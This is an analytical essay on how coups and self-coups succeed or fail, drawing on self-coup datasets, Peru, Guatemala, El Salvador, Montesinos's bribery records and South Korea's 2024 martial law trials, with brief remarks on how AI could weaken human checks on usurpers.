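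A rule that several people must approve a payment has to cover every route to the money. The State Bank's managers never approved the transfer, so the Bolsheviks went to the people with the keys. O'Donnell writes that the bank had eight safes, each with two copies of its keys held by different officials. If each key-holder had an even chance of giving in and either copy could open a safe, the chance of opening a given safe would be 75%. Requiring both keys would lower it to 25%. But if each safe held enough money, the Bolsheviks would still have had a 90% chance of opening at least one. A single vault that needed both keys would have kept their chance at 25%, even with far fewer people to refuse.

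People who approve payments need protection from dismissal, as do those who approve orders to automated units. The Bolsheviks removed Shipov and both his assistants within about a day, and the replacements couldn't use their new authority immediately only because they didn't know how the bank worked. If software ran the procedures, appointing one obedient manager might be enough to control payments.

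Officials may be less willing to refuse a leader who has legal authority, even when none of them has been replaced. German officials could reject Kapp easily because he was attacking the constitutional president. Twelve years later, the president himself appointed Franz von Papen chancellor, and later Hitler. Brecht writes that most ministerial officials supported the president both against Kapp and under these chancellors. A bank that pays only those with lawful authority would have stopped Kapp, but it might pay a president who had just dissolved parliament without consulting anyone.

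## The record of self-coups

When a president closes parliament, the treasury already pays the state's bills on the president's authority, so there is no need to take money from the central bank by force. Ministries already carry out the president's orders, and many generals owe the president their posts. The president can therefore often succeed if people keep doing their usual jobs, without having to persuade them to break with routine as a colonel would.

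A president attempting a self-coup has to get past people who do not answer to the president: legislators, judges, election officials, and anyone who can enforce term limits. According to Chin and Wright in Asia Times, over half of self-coup attempts in democracies target the legislature or the judiciary. Only about a quarter involve a declaration of emergency, and roughly one leader in five suspends or annuls the constitution. Most self-coups are therefore less dramatic than a televised decree with tanks outside parliament, but the dramatic ones give the clearest evidence of who obeyed and who refused.

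### Why the success rates disagree

According to a widely quoted estimate by the Colpus dataset team, there were 148 self-coup attempts between 1946 and the start of 2021, 110 in autocracies and 38 in democracies. About a third of the attempts by elected leaders on Chin and Wright's list took place in the ten years before December 2024.

Goldsmith combined eight datasets with new research and found 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. The near match with 148 offers limited reassurance because the total depends on how strictly self-coups are defined. Goldsmith requires a self-coup to be sudden and illegal, with the incumbent directly involved, and lists another 90 events that did not fully meet these criteria. Including all of them would raise the total by 61%.

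Success rates differ even more than the totals.

| Source | What counts | Period | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chin and Wright | Illegal action by an elected leader to gain power or stay in office | 1945–2024 | 46 | Over 80% |
| Zhu | Staying in office beyond the original limit, sometimes by formally legal steps | 1945–2023 | 83 | 77% |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues, dictatorships | Coercive interference with another branch of government | 1951–2021 | 21 | 86% |
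| Pion-Berlin and colleagues, presidential democracies | Coercive interference with another branch of government | 1951–2021 | 7 | 29% |

The second row comes from Zhu's doctoral thesis, *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (2024), which counts an event as an "autocoup" only if the leader tried to stay in office longer. That rule excludes 229 of the 279 events in an earlier dataset of "incumbent takeovers", because those leaders gained power but did not try to extend their time in office. Zhu includes Fujimori for Peru's 1993 constitution, which let him run again, but not for his closure of Congress in 1992. But Zhu also includes some extensions that followed the constitution's own amendment procedure, which Chin and Wright leave out.

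Zhu also breaks the results down by method.

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing re-election where the rules had barred it | 37 | 26 |
| Removing term limits | 10 | 10 |
| Becoming leader for life | 7 | 7 |
| Delaying elections | 5 | 5 |
| One-time extension for the current leader | 5 | 4 |
| Lengthening the term | 5 | 4 |
| Moving power to a different office | 4 | 2 |
| Cancelling elections | 3 | 3 |
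| Ruling through a figurehead | 3 | 3 |
| Refusing to accept election results | 3 | 0 |
| Rigging elections | 1 | 0 |

Five methods never failed, including some of the most blatant. Zhu infers that success depends on how much control a leader already has over soldiers, judges and legislators, and hardly at all on legality. That seems right, because a president who expected resistance would not try to become leader for life. The 100% success rate is therefore little guide to whether a weaker president would succeed with the same methods. Without those five methods, the overall success rate falls from 77% to 65%.

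The figurehead cases succeed partly because of how Zhu defines them. Zhu counts a case only if a standard dataset of national leaders still lists the former officeholder as the person really in charge, as it does for Vladimir Putin after 2008, so a president whose chosen successor took real power would never appear as a failure. The figures for refusing election results are unreliable because the thesis reports no successes in three attempts in its table but one in four in its text.

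The low success rate for presidential democracies rests on only seven cases, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true rate were 80%, seven attempts would produce two or fewer successes only about once in 200 times. Pion-Berlin and colleagues probably selected a harder kind of attempt, in which a president openly coerces a legislature or court that has its own base of power. Dictators who shut down a rubber-stamp parliament seldom meet much resistance, and neither do presidents whose allies have already changed the rules.

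Even a very well-documented event can be difficult to classify. The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) classifies the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both an attempted self-coup and an attempted coup by dissidents. The choice of category determines whether President Trump's supporters count as his accomplices or as plotters in their own right.

### Three presidents who tried to close a legislature

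In Peru in 1992, Guatemala in 1993 and Peru again in 2022, elected presidents announced that they were dissolving Congress and reorganising the courts. The first stayed in power for eight more years, the second lasted a week, and police detained the third the same afternoon.

| | Peru, April 1992 | Guatemala, May 1993 | Peru, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Declared support and surrounded Congress | Went along at first, then withdrew support | Refused publicly, together with the police |
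| Courts | Soldiers closed them and the president purged them | Constitutional Court ruled against the president the same day | Senior judges condemned the move |
| Media | Soldiers occupied newsrooms | Editors defied censors | Stayed open and reported the resignations |
| Ministers | Prime minister resigned, most others stayed | Defence minister and vice-president backed the president at first | Several resigned within about an hour |
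| Business | Largely accepted it | Main association turned against the president | Main association condemned it |

Alberto Fujimori's party held only a handful of seats in Congress, which resisted his demand for extraordinary powers to fight terrorism, as Pion-Berlin and colleagues recount. On the night of 5 April 1992, he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress. The armed forces' joint command declared its support. Fujimori had appointed its head, General Nicolás Hermoza, a few months earlier. Tanks encircled Congress and kept its members out, while soldiers entered newspaper offices and broadcasting stations and confined leading politicians to their homes.

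The prime minister resigned, but the economy minister and most of the cabinet stayed, so the ministries kept working. Business leaders largely accepted the coup, and polls found that most people in Lima approved of it. Fujimori then dismissed 13 Supreme Court judges and the whole constitutional tribunal. Later that month, members of the closed Congress swore in one of his vice-presidents as the lawful president, but no ministry or garrison obeyed him.

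Foreign governments had more influence. The United States suspended most of its aid, and Fujimori promised the Organization of American States that he would hold elections for a new congress, which his supporters won in November. Later, his intelligence adviser Vladimiro Montesinos bought much of the cooperation that soldiers had compelled in 1992.

**Serrano.** Guatemala's president, Jorge Serrano, was under investigation for corruption and feared impeachment. On 25 May 1993 he closely copied Fujimori's self-coup, including the plan for a new constituent assembly, and the army's commanders initially accepted it. But the Constitutional Court met the same day and declared his decree void. Serrano needed the electoral tribunal to organise a vote for the new assembly, but its members refused. Editors resisted the censors he sent. One newspaper, *Siglo Veintiuno* ("Twenty-first Century"), published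 as *Siglo Catorce* ("Fourteenth Century") with its censored articles blacked out.

Washington threatened to withdraw Guatemala's trade preferences, which gave exporters a strong reason to want Serrano gone. The main business association, CACIF, joined unions and civic groups in seeking a way to end the crisis. On 31 May the court told the ministers of defence and the interior to help enforce its ruling. The next day the army abandoned Serrano, and the defence minister announced his departure. The court then ruled that the vice-president could not succeed him because he had taken part in the self-coup. On 5 June Congress elected as president the human rights ombudsman, Ramiro de León Carpio, who had escaped when police came to detain him on the first day of the self-coup.

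**Castillo.** On the afternoon of 7 December 2022, Peru's Congress was due to vote on removing President Pedro Castillo. Shortly before noon that day, he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and would govern by decree. No tanks appeared, and the head of the national police later testified that Castillo had phoned and ordered him to close Congress, and that he did not comply.

Ministers began resigning almost at once, several on social media. The head of the Constitutional Tribunal called the announcement a coup. The armed forces and police said in a joint statement that they would not support acts against the constitution. Congress brought its vote forward and removed Castillo with 101 votes, about two hours after his speech. He set off for the Mexican embassy, but his police escort received orders to detain him and drove him to a police station.

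### Why the soldiers moved, or didn't

Pion-Berlin and colleagues examined nine self-coups in democracies. The army backed all three that succeeded, in Pakistan, Uruguay and Peru, but only one of the six that failed, in El Salvador in 2020. GIGA reports a scholarly consensus that a self-coup needs at least tacit support from the security forces.

A president who wants to close the legislature probably needs more than tacit support from the military. A colonel can win if most units stay in barracks, because the few that join the plot carry out the coup. Castillo had no units, so even if the army had stayed in barracks and issued no statement, Congress would still have met and voted. Fujimori, by contrast, needed soldiers at a few doors and the public agreement of their commanders, and he had both before he spoke.

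Guatemala shows that the army's backing can depend on other people. The commanders who abandoned Serrano in June had accepted his decree in May. In the week between, they learned that the judges would not submit, the election officials would not supply a replacement for Congress, and the economy might suffer. The court's order also gave them a lawful reason to change sides. We can't tell which of these mattered most, but the army's initial consent was not enough to keep Serrano in power.

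Popularity only partly explains why Fujimori's self-coup succeeded and Castillo's failed. Fujimori's move was popular and Castillo himself was not, but in 2022 Peruvians disliked their Congress even more than their president. The security forces would not help Castillo dissolve Congress, but they were willing to use force for the successor Congress swore in. In the weeks after his fall, they killed dozens of people who were protesting against her.

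Castillo's ministers may also have resigned because of what happened after the 1992 self-coup. In 2007 a Peruvian court convicted several of Fujimori's former ministers for their part in it, so Castillo's ministers had good reason to expect the same treatment if they stayed and he lost. Their public resignations also showed commanders that the president was alone. This is Singh's coordination game with ministers in place of officers. However, the resignations and the military statement came so close together that nobody can show that one caused the other.

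Chin and Wright say that most failed self-coups fail because military and party elites defect. Leaders whose self-coups fail also rarely stay in office. Chin and Wright know of only one who lasted more than a year afterwards, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, and he had to agree to an early election in which he would not stand. The risk of losing office gives presidents a strong reason to look for a slower way to expand their power.

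### Gradual takeovers and the order of targets

Incumbents have long changed the rules from inside. In *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) compiled a dataset of more than 1,900 regimes between 1789 and 2016 and found that regimes most often ended through coups or transformations guided by the incumbent. The data show how regimes ended but not which institution gave way first.

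Haggard and Kaufman compare 16 countries that went through democratic backsliding. In their account, polarisation helps an aspiring autocrat win office and the compliant legislature on which the later steps depend. According to the V-Dem Institute's 2021 democracy report, governments typically attack the media and civil society early and undermine elections later. In *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (2022), Yuko Sato and colleagues at V-Dem study the order of attacks directly. They argue that a would-be autocrat has reason to start with courts and legislatures, because these can block every later step.

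These accounts differ on the first target, and the data may be too coarse to settle it. V-Dem relies largely on experts who rate each institution for each year. If a government packs a court in January and takes over a broadcaster in November, both ratings fall in the same year. Experts who already distrust a leader may also mark down several institutions together.

El Salvador gives a clearer view of the order, because its president tried both routes. In February 2020 Nayib Bukele entered the legislature with about 50 heavily armed soldiers and police, and gave its members a week to approve a loan for his security plan. The Supreme Court ruled against him and he withdrew the threat, so Pion-Berlin and colleagues code this as a failure despite the army's support. (Bukele kept his job, so Chin and Wright evidently do not count it as a failed self-coup.)

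A year later Bukele's party won a large majority. On the new legislature's first day, 1 May 2021, 64 of its 84 members voted to dismiss the attorney general and the five judges who ruled on constitutional questions. In September the replacement judges decided that a president could serve consecutive terms, and in 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits. The army had backed Bukele all along, but the legislature's membership changed between 2020 and 2021.

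The order in which a president wins control of institutions matters, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a president needs the legislature, the constitutional court and the election authority, and has a 50% chance of winning over each. If the three decide independently, the president gets all of them about 12% of the time. Now suppose a friendly legislature can appoint the judges and election officials, which raises the president's chance with each of those two bodies to 90%. The president then succeeds about 40% of the time, even though the chance of winning the legislature is still 50%, because the other two bodies no longer decide independently of it.

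A president without enough votes to change the constitution has to find other ways around it. Poland's Law and Justice party, which governed from 2015 to 2023, had a majority but not the two-thirds it needed for amendments. President Andrzej Duda declined to swear in three constitutional judges whom the previous parliament had lawfully elected, and in 2016 the prime minister's office refused to publish rulings it disliked. Both refusals helped the government, whereas in Petrograd officials withheld routine work to resist a new government.

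Leaders seem to get past term limits most easily when their allies already control the courts, or when they seek only a small extension. Of the 22 Latin American cases in Zhu's data, 14 were attempts to allow re-election or immediate re-election, and nine of these succeeded. Many of the leaders then left after a second term. Argentina's Carlos Menem obtained one extra term through an amendment in 1994, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected his argument for another. In Nicaragua, the Supreme Court allowed Daniel Ortega to run again, and the legislature later removed the limit.

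Voters can still reverse a long takeover if votes are counted honestly enough. Orbán's party used its two-thirds majority after 2010 to rewrite Hungary's constitution, media rules and electoral law, but he still lost the 2026 election. This suggests why the election authority matters so much late in the process, when courts and legislators may no longer refuse anything. Democracy still suffers in the meantime. Zhu finds that a country's democracy score typically recovers within two years of an ordinary coup but stays down over the same period after an autocoup.

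### Whom an incumbent still needs

A colonel staging a coup first needs neighbouring commanders, who only have to stay out of the way, and people who can broadcast an announcement. The colonel needs officials and bankers later. An incumbent staging a self-coup can usually count on officials, the treasury and a television audience, at least at first.

Whose cooperation a president needs depends on how he takes over. To close a legislature by force, he needs a few units willing to bar the doors, commanders willing to endorse them in public, and ministers willing to share the blame. He also needs someone to fill the gap afterwards, as Guatemala's president needed election officials to do. A gradual takeover may not need soldiers in the streets, but it needs a legislative majority, a handful of judges and eventually the people who run elections.

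Finance appears on both lists in different forms. The central bank in Petrograd could question whether the new government had lawful authority to spend. That check was missing in Peru and Guatemala, where the president's signature had been valid the day before the self-coup and staff had little reason to stop accepting it. The financial pressure there came from exporters, foreign governments and lenders, who had no duty to obey either president.

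AI could replace some of the people an incumbent must control more easily than others. It could replace soldiers, and a police chief who ignored an order would matter less if machines took the order directly. It can't replace legislators or judges in the same way, because a president needs the legal force of their votes and rulings. But Guatemala's court needed the army to enforce its judgment. If the machines that enforce the law answered only to the president, judges could keep refusing to cooperate, but their refusal would have no effect.

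To guard against self-coups, a rule that keeps people necessary should protect them from dismissal, and some of them should owe their posts to someone other than the president. The rule also has to specify whose instructions count when the president disagrees with the legislature or the courts. On 7 December 2022, Peru's generals and police had about two hours to decide whose instructions to follow.

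## What Peru's bribery records reveal about the price of each check

In 1992 President Alberto Fujimori used soldiers to close Peru's Congress. By the late 1990s Peru had a Congress again, along with courts, elections and private television channels, but Fujimori's intelligence adviser, Vladimiro Montesinos, was bribing many of the people who ran them and keeping records of the payments. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records to compare what he paid legislators, judges and broadcasters. They concluded that television was the strongest check on the government because Montesinos paid by far the most for it. The prices are good evidence of who could bargain with Montesinos, but weaker evidence of which check mattered most.

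### Why Montesinos kept records

The army discharged Montesinos on charges of selling secret documents to the United States, and in the 1980s he was a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers. Fujimori, a political novice when he won the presidency in 1990, appointed him to run the national intelligence service, the SIN. Montesinos, now 81, is in prison for killings by a military death squad, and a court has refused to release him before 2037, according to La Prensa Austral's *Confirman que Vladimiro Montesinos, exasesor de Alberto Fujimori, continuará en prisión* (2026).

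No court was likely to enforce a contract for a bribe, so Montesinos needed other ways to hold people to their deals. He usually paid in monthly instalments, which gave them a reason to keep cooperating. Opposition legislators who changed sides signed a receipt, a request to join Fujimori's party and a promise on their honour. The owners of Channel 2 signed a contract giving him control of its news for $500,000 a month. They had to let him review each day's news programmes in advance and get his written approval for anything related to politics.

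Montesinos also filmed his meetings, and told some of his visitors so. The tapes proved that the visitors had taken his money. They could also have destroyed President Fujimori, which made it hard for him to dismiss Montesinos. McMillan and Zoido suspect that Montesinos also made the tapes to keep track of who had promised what, because he was dealing with more than 1,600 people.

The two researchers obtained receipts from a Peruvian journalist and read transcripts covering 66 of the meetings. They also used congressional reports, insiders' testimony and their own interviews, including some with the chief prosecutors. Their figures cover 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos's main aim was to win Fujimori a third term. A court later confirmed part of the story when Fujimori pleaded guilty to bribery and illegal wiretapping, according to JURIST's *Peru ex-president Fujimori sentenced to 6 years for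 illegal wiretapping and bribery* (2009). CTV News reported that the bribes went to 13 congressmen, a television station and a newspaper's editorial board.

### The prices

| Group | Usual monthly payment | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges |
| Owners of the three largest private channels | About $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million for all channels |

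A legislator's official pay in 1995 was about $4,500 a month, plus the same again for expenses. One congresswoman bargained for three weeks, with advice from her husband, a mayor, and got $50,000 a month in bribes. Channel 4, which had the largest audience, received $1.5 million a month, five times as much as all the opposition legislators together.

McMillan and Zoido put the typical channel owner's bribe at about a hundred times a legislator's. That ratio is right for Channel 4 and a congressman on $15,000, but for Channel 2 it is about 33. The judges' total is partly a guess, because the receipts add up to about $100,000 a month and the rest is an allowance for 26 other judges whose payments are unknown. Still, these errors would have to be enormous to change the order of the checks by price.

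### Ten votes or every channel

McMillan and Zoido explain the gap partly by how many people Montesinos had to bribe. Congress had 120 members, and Fujimori's party won 51 seats in 2000, so it needed ten more votes for a majority. Montesinos paid 12 opposition members to switch parties, two more than necessary, so that no single vote could decide the outcome. He paid another five to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. He needed only these 17 of the 69 opposition members, so he could pass over a legislator who asked for too much and bribe a cheaper one.

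Similarly, three of the five Supreme Court judges could decide a case, and in the lower courts Montesinos could sometimes steer a sensitive case to a friendly judge. By 1997, 73% of the judiciary held provisional posts, so the government could dismiss them.

Television was different because one independent channel could broadcast what the others were hiding. Bribing four of five channels would therefore have been worth less than four-fifths as much to the government as bribing all five, so each owner could hold out for a large share of what silencing them all was worth.

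In an invented example, suppose a majority in Congress is worth $6 million a month to a buyer, and silence from all five private broadcasters is worth the same. Economists sometimes divide such gains using the Shapley value, which bases each person's share on how often that person would complete the deal if everyone joined in a random order.

- **Five channels, all needed.** Whoever joins last completes the deal. The buyer and the five channels each have a one in six chance of being last, so each channel gets $1 million.
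- **Ten of 69 legislators needed.** A legislator completes the deal only by joining eleventh, with the buyer among the ten who joined earlier. The chance of this is 1/70 × 10/69, or one in 483, so each legislator gets about $12,400.

In this example, a channel costs about 80 times as much as a legislator, although the buyer values the two checks equally. A large price gap can therefore come entirely from bargaining power, so it doesn't prove that the more expensive check is stronger. The resemblance to Peru's prices is partly luck, because all 69 legislators receive something under the formula, whereas Montesinos paid only 17.

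McMillan and Zoido also argue that more was at stake with television. Citizens who might bring down a government face the same coordination problem as Singh's officers, and a broadcast about the government's crimes can help them solve it.

They write V(M, J) for the value of control to Montesinos, where M is 1 if he controls the media and J is 1 if he controls the judges. They claim that V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, but V(0, 1) = 0, which means that controlling the judges is useful only if he also controls the media. A general at one of Montesinos's meetings evidently agreed: "If we do not control the television we do not do anything."

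### The tape on Channel N

Montesinos never bought Channel N, a cable news channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers. He may have thought it harmless, or its owners may have refused to sell. They also owned *El Comercio*, a financially sound newspaper with a reputation to protect.

Montesinos's bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, took a tape from his office that showed him paying an opposition congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. On 14 September 2000, two other opposition congressmen presented it at a press conference in Lima. Channel N broadcast it repeatedly, and activists set up large screens in the streets for people without cable. Montesinos told the owners of the other channels to play it down, warning them, "If I am screwed, then so are all of you," but they started showing it anyway.

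Within days, Fujimori announced new elections in which he would not stand. On 19 November he resigned from a hotel in Tokyo (*The Permanent Coup*, 2005, the opening chapter of Catherine Conaghan's history of the regime).

The government was already weak by then. Economic growth had averaged only 1.2% a year since 1998, and an election that many people considered rigged had set off street protests. *The Fall of the Alberto Fujimori Government* argues that existing electoral and institutional rules also contributed to the regime change.

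Also in 2000, an opposition politician in Ukraine released secret recordings of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass his opponents. Thousands of people demonstrated, but Kuchma, unlike Peru's president, stayed in power. The recordings had no video, and because Kuchma controlled newspapers and television, transcripts appeared on the internet instead. This fits McMillan and Zoido's view of television, but the two countries differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate television's effect.

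### What the prices leave out

Rich people usually want more money for the same favour. The judges' bribes were one and a half to four times their official salaries, which would hardly have interested the owner of a television channel. But wealth doesn't fully explain the owners' higher price, because their channels were heavily in debt. Channels 2 and 4 owed one bank about $13 million, and Montesinos arranged for the bank to refinance the loans. McMillan and Zoido think more solvent owners might have cost even more to bribe.

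The small channels' low prices are harder to explain, because if any channel could expose the scheme, a small one should have been able to demand about as much as a large one. The recorded payment to Channel 9 was $50,000, for dismissing two journalists. Channel 13 dismissed a popular commentator in return for business help and favours in court. Montesinos seems to have paid for audience size. The prices show which channels he feared, and he underestimated Channel N, which had one of the smallest audiences but was the first to broadcast the tape.

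Channel 13's deal also shows that the prices depended on one another. Because Montesinos had already paid judges and gained influence over them, he could offer the channel's owner help in court, which reduced the amount he had to pay for television.

Montesinos could also punish an owner who refused. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, said he had turned down $19 million for a veto over its news. After the channel reported in 1997 on torture by the SIN and on Montesinos's income, the government took away Ivcher's citizenship. Foreigners could not own television channels, and a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders friendlier to Montesinos. The seizure led to protests in Lima and condemnation from the US House of Representatives, but owners who might lose their whole company can't bargain as hard.

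Congress was cheap to bribe partly because Fujimori already had most of the votes he needed, and the bribes in 2000 were for only the last ten. *The Permanent Coup* calls Congress the "linchpin" of the strategy for hollowing out Peru's democracy, and indispensable to the legal groundwork for re-election. A ruler can therefore pay little to control an institution he cannot do without.

The largest gap in the bribery records is the army, which Montesinos controlled mainly through promotions. By 2000 his appointees held all 17 top military posts. Thirteen of them had been his classmates at the military academy, and one was his brother-in-law. *Limits to the Fundamental Rights of the Military in Peru* (Sigüeñas Alvarado and Lino Paliza, 2023) describes how the regime changed the law on promotions and spied on officers. In March 1999 the head of the joint command called 400 military and police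 officers to a meeting to sign a document supporting the 1992 self-coup. Anyone who refused could expect to be asked to retire, or worse.

A promotion costs the ruler almost nothing, but it can be worth an entire career to the officer. The defence ministry even gave money to the SIN, about $40 million between 1992 and 2000. None of this means that soldiers were a weaker check than television presenters.

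Some officers did grow rich, though not from the payments that McMillan and Zoido counted. An inquiry by Peru's Congress described a network of ministers and officers from all three services who favoured arms suppliers linked to Montesinos. The Swiss government's *Montesinos case* (2002) reports that General Nicolás Hermoza, who led the joint command for six years, agreed to give up $21 million from Swiss accounts. The money came from bribes on arms deals and from the military budget. Over six years, that would average about $290,000 a month, roughly as much as all the opposition legislators together received. Nobody has shown that this money bought his loyalty, but a list of what Montesinos's allies were paid is incomplete without it.

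People who would not take a bribe at any price are also missing from the records. Montesinos claimed not to care about the newspaper *El Comercio* because it printed only 80,000 copies, but that may have been an excuse for failing to buy it.

### Checks that one person can exercise

Even if the prices don't rank the checks, McMillan and Zoido identify a difference that matters for safeguards. A court or legislature stops an act only if enough members refuse, but with some other checks, one person can stop or expose it.

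The table shows a usurper's chance of success if each person has a 70% chance of giving in, independently of the others.

| People involved | Any one can stop or expose the act | A majority must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 84% |
| 15 | 0.5% | 95% |

Adding people makes a check much stronger if any one of them can exercise it. But if a majority must refuse, and each person is more likely than not to give in, adding people makes the check weaker. Requiring a majority also helps a usurper who can choose whom to bribe, because the usurper can skip the most expensive members.

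If everyone had a veto, one stubborn or corrupt person could stop lawful work. Letting everyone expose an act is less disruptive, since a false alarm need not stop anything. But exposure only works if the public, or someone with the power to intervene, responds. It worked in Peru because Pinchi had access to the evidence, two congressmen were willing to present it and a channel was willing to broadcast it. If any of these had been missing, the tape might have had little effect.

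People must also be able to bear the consequences of speaking. Montesinos's tapes made his accomplices afraid that if he fell, they would too, and Ivcher's treatment was a warning to other owners. A safeguard that relies on exposure would need to protect people from expropriation as well as dismissal, and perhaps offer leniency to those who have already taken part.

AI could remove this kind of check without replacing any judges or legislators. If software had kept Montesinos's accounts and filed his tapes, he might not have needed a bookkeeper who could take a tape. If five channels used the same AI system to select their news, whoever controlled that system could silence all five without bargaining with their owners. Preserving a check that any one person can exercise therefore means giving several people direct access to the records and keeping the outlets they might turn to under separate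 control.

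## South Korea's martial law of December 2024, function by function

The trials that followed South Korea's martial law show who cooperated during a single night, whereas Peru's records show what cooperation cost over several years. The trials could establish this because investigators collected phone logs, commanders' notes and sworn testimony from people at every level, from the president down to colonels at the scene.

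President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024. The opposition held a majority in the National Assembly and had been impeaching his officials and cutting his budget. A decree in force from 11 p.m. banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. But the constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it, so 151 of the 300 members could end it within hours if they met and voted to do so.

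### What the courts have decided

On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court found Yoon guilty of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. In a summary that appears in English in The Asia Business Daily's *"Seizing Parliament Is Equivalent to Treason"*, the judge twice called the dispatch of troops to the Assembly the core of the case. The crime was using force to paralyse the legislature for a considerable time. An unlawful declaration of martial law alone was not enough for a conviction because, as Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains, the court did not want to deter presidents from using the army in a real emergency.

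The court found too little evidence for the prosecutors' claim that Yoon had spent about a year preparing for a long dictatorship. It concluded that he decided on 1 December to seize the Assembly, by force if necessary, and thought the measures "too crude and poorly prepared" to have come from long planning. Defence minister Kim Yong-hyun, who did most of the planning, was sentenced to 30 years in prison.

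| Case | Latest decision | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon, leading an insurrection | Life in prison, February 2026 | Appeal ruling due on 26 January 2027 |
| Yoon, obstruction of justice and related charges | Seven years, July 2026 | Final |
| Yoon, drone flights into North Korea | 23 years on appeal, cut from 30, on 4 December 2026 | Further appeal possible |
| Yoon, perjury | Acquittal, November 2026 | Final |
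| Han Duck-soo, prime minister | Supreme Court overturned a 15-year sentence, November 2026 | Back with the appeals court |
| Five military commanders | Nine to 18 years, September 2026 | First-instance ruling |
| Eight other officers | Acquittal, October 2026 | First-instance ruling |

Prosecutors are again asking for the death penalty in the main case (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026). The appeals judges could still revise the account of who ordered what. The case that led to Yoon's seven-year sentence was the first of his martial law cases to reach the Supreme Court (ABC News, *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026).

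### How 190 lawmakers got in

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law |
| About 10:50 p.m. | Police close the Assembly's gates |
| About 11:07 p.m. | Police begin letting lawmakers through |
| About 11:37 p.m. | Police shut everyone out |
| About 11:50 p.m. | The first helicopters land special forces at the Assembly |
| About 12:33 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
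| About 1:00 a.m. | The Assembly votes to lift martial law |
| About 4:30 a.m. | Yoon gives way |

The police mostly complied. Cho Ji-ho, the national police chief, had learned only that day that troops were coming. His officers closed the National Assembly's gates, relaxed the closure for about half an hour, and closed them completely once they had seen the decree. General Park An-su, whom Yoon had just put in charge of martial law, had asked Cho to block access. Mok Hyun-tae, who led the police guards at the Assembly, kept restricting entry but quietly let some lawmakers and officials in, while others climbed the fence.

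All 190 lawmakers who reached the chamber voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's party, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea*. That was 39 more than they needed. Nobody has shown how many came through the gates during the half-hour gap, but if 40 or more could not have got in any other way, the vote would have failed without it.

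The special forces also arrived late. Their helicopters needed clearance to enter restricted airspace over Seoul, and the colonel responsible, Kim Moon-sang, later told lawmakers that he had withheld it because nobody would tell him what the flight was for. Army headquarters approved the flight after a delay of about 40 minutes. Soldiers entered the main building only about 27 minutes before the vote. Without the delay, they would have had more than an hour inside before the vote, assuming they did everything else at the same pace.

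Lawmakers and citizens used the time to barricade the Assembly's entrances, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* adds that the troops hesitated when unarmed citizens blocked their way. The speaker, Woo Won-shik, delayed the vote until he was sure that the procedure was correct, which left Yoon no technical ground for ignoring the result.

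### Orders to clear the chamber and arrest 14 people

Yoon wanted the lawmakers out of the National Assembly. The Constitutional Court, which removed him from office in April 2025, found that he told the special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, to "break down the doors and remove those inside", according to The Asia Business Daily. He told Lee Jin-woo, who led the Capital Defense Command, to have soldiers carry members out one by one. Lee passed the order down, according to 최 (2026), *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년*.

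Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, one of Lee's subordinates, did not carry out the order. He testified to the Constitutional Court that he told Lee his unit could not do it alone and asked him to reconsider. He also told a follow-up force to wait on the far side of a bridge. His testimony is the clearest evidence of an officer who received an explicit order to remove lawmakers and held back.

The planned arrests depended on Yeo In-hyung, head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command. Kim, the defence minister, read him a list of 14 people. The teams arrested nobody, but the court found that those who set out understood that they should first seize Woo, Lee Jae Myung (then opposition leader, now president) and Han Dong-hoon (then leader of Yoon's party). Yeo needed help to find the people on the list. Hong Jang-won, deputy director of the national intelligence agency, testified that he phoned Yeo after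 a call from Yoon. By his account, Yeo read out the names, but Hong stopped writing them down partway through and did not trace anyone. Yoon disputes Hong's account of the night.

Kim had told the commanders only part of the plan. According to the February judgment, he gave hints because he wanted secrecy and expected resistance, and the commanders guessed the rest. They thought soldiers had to obey, but they felt both hope and fear that the plan would not go ahead.

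Keeping people ignorant makes them less likely to refuse and protects them in court. Under the February ruling, people who used force that night committed insurrection only if they knew its purpose was to subvert the constitution. A senior police investigator escaped conviction because he might have thought the arrest teams were a routine request under the martial law manual. The Korea Herald's *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint* (2026) reports that in October the same court acquitted two generals, and six officers charged over sending troops, because it saw no proof that they meant to subvert the constitution. The court held that the officers had carried out orders without knowing the details, according to Seoul Shinmun's *내란죄 ‘국헌문란’ 엄격히 따지는 법원… 종합특검 추가 기소 사건 입증 난항 우려* (2026). This may be fair to them, but it means officers run less risk if they ask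 no questions.

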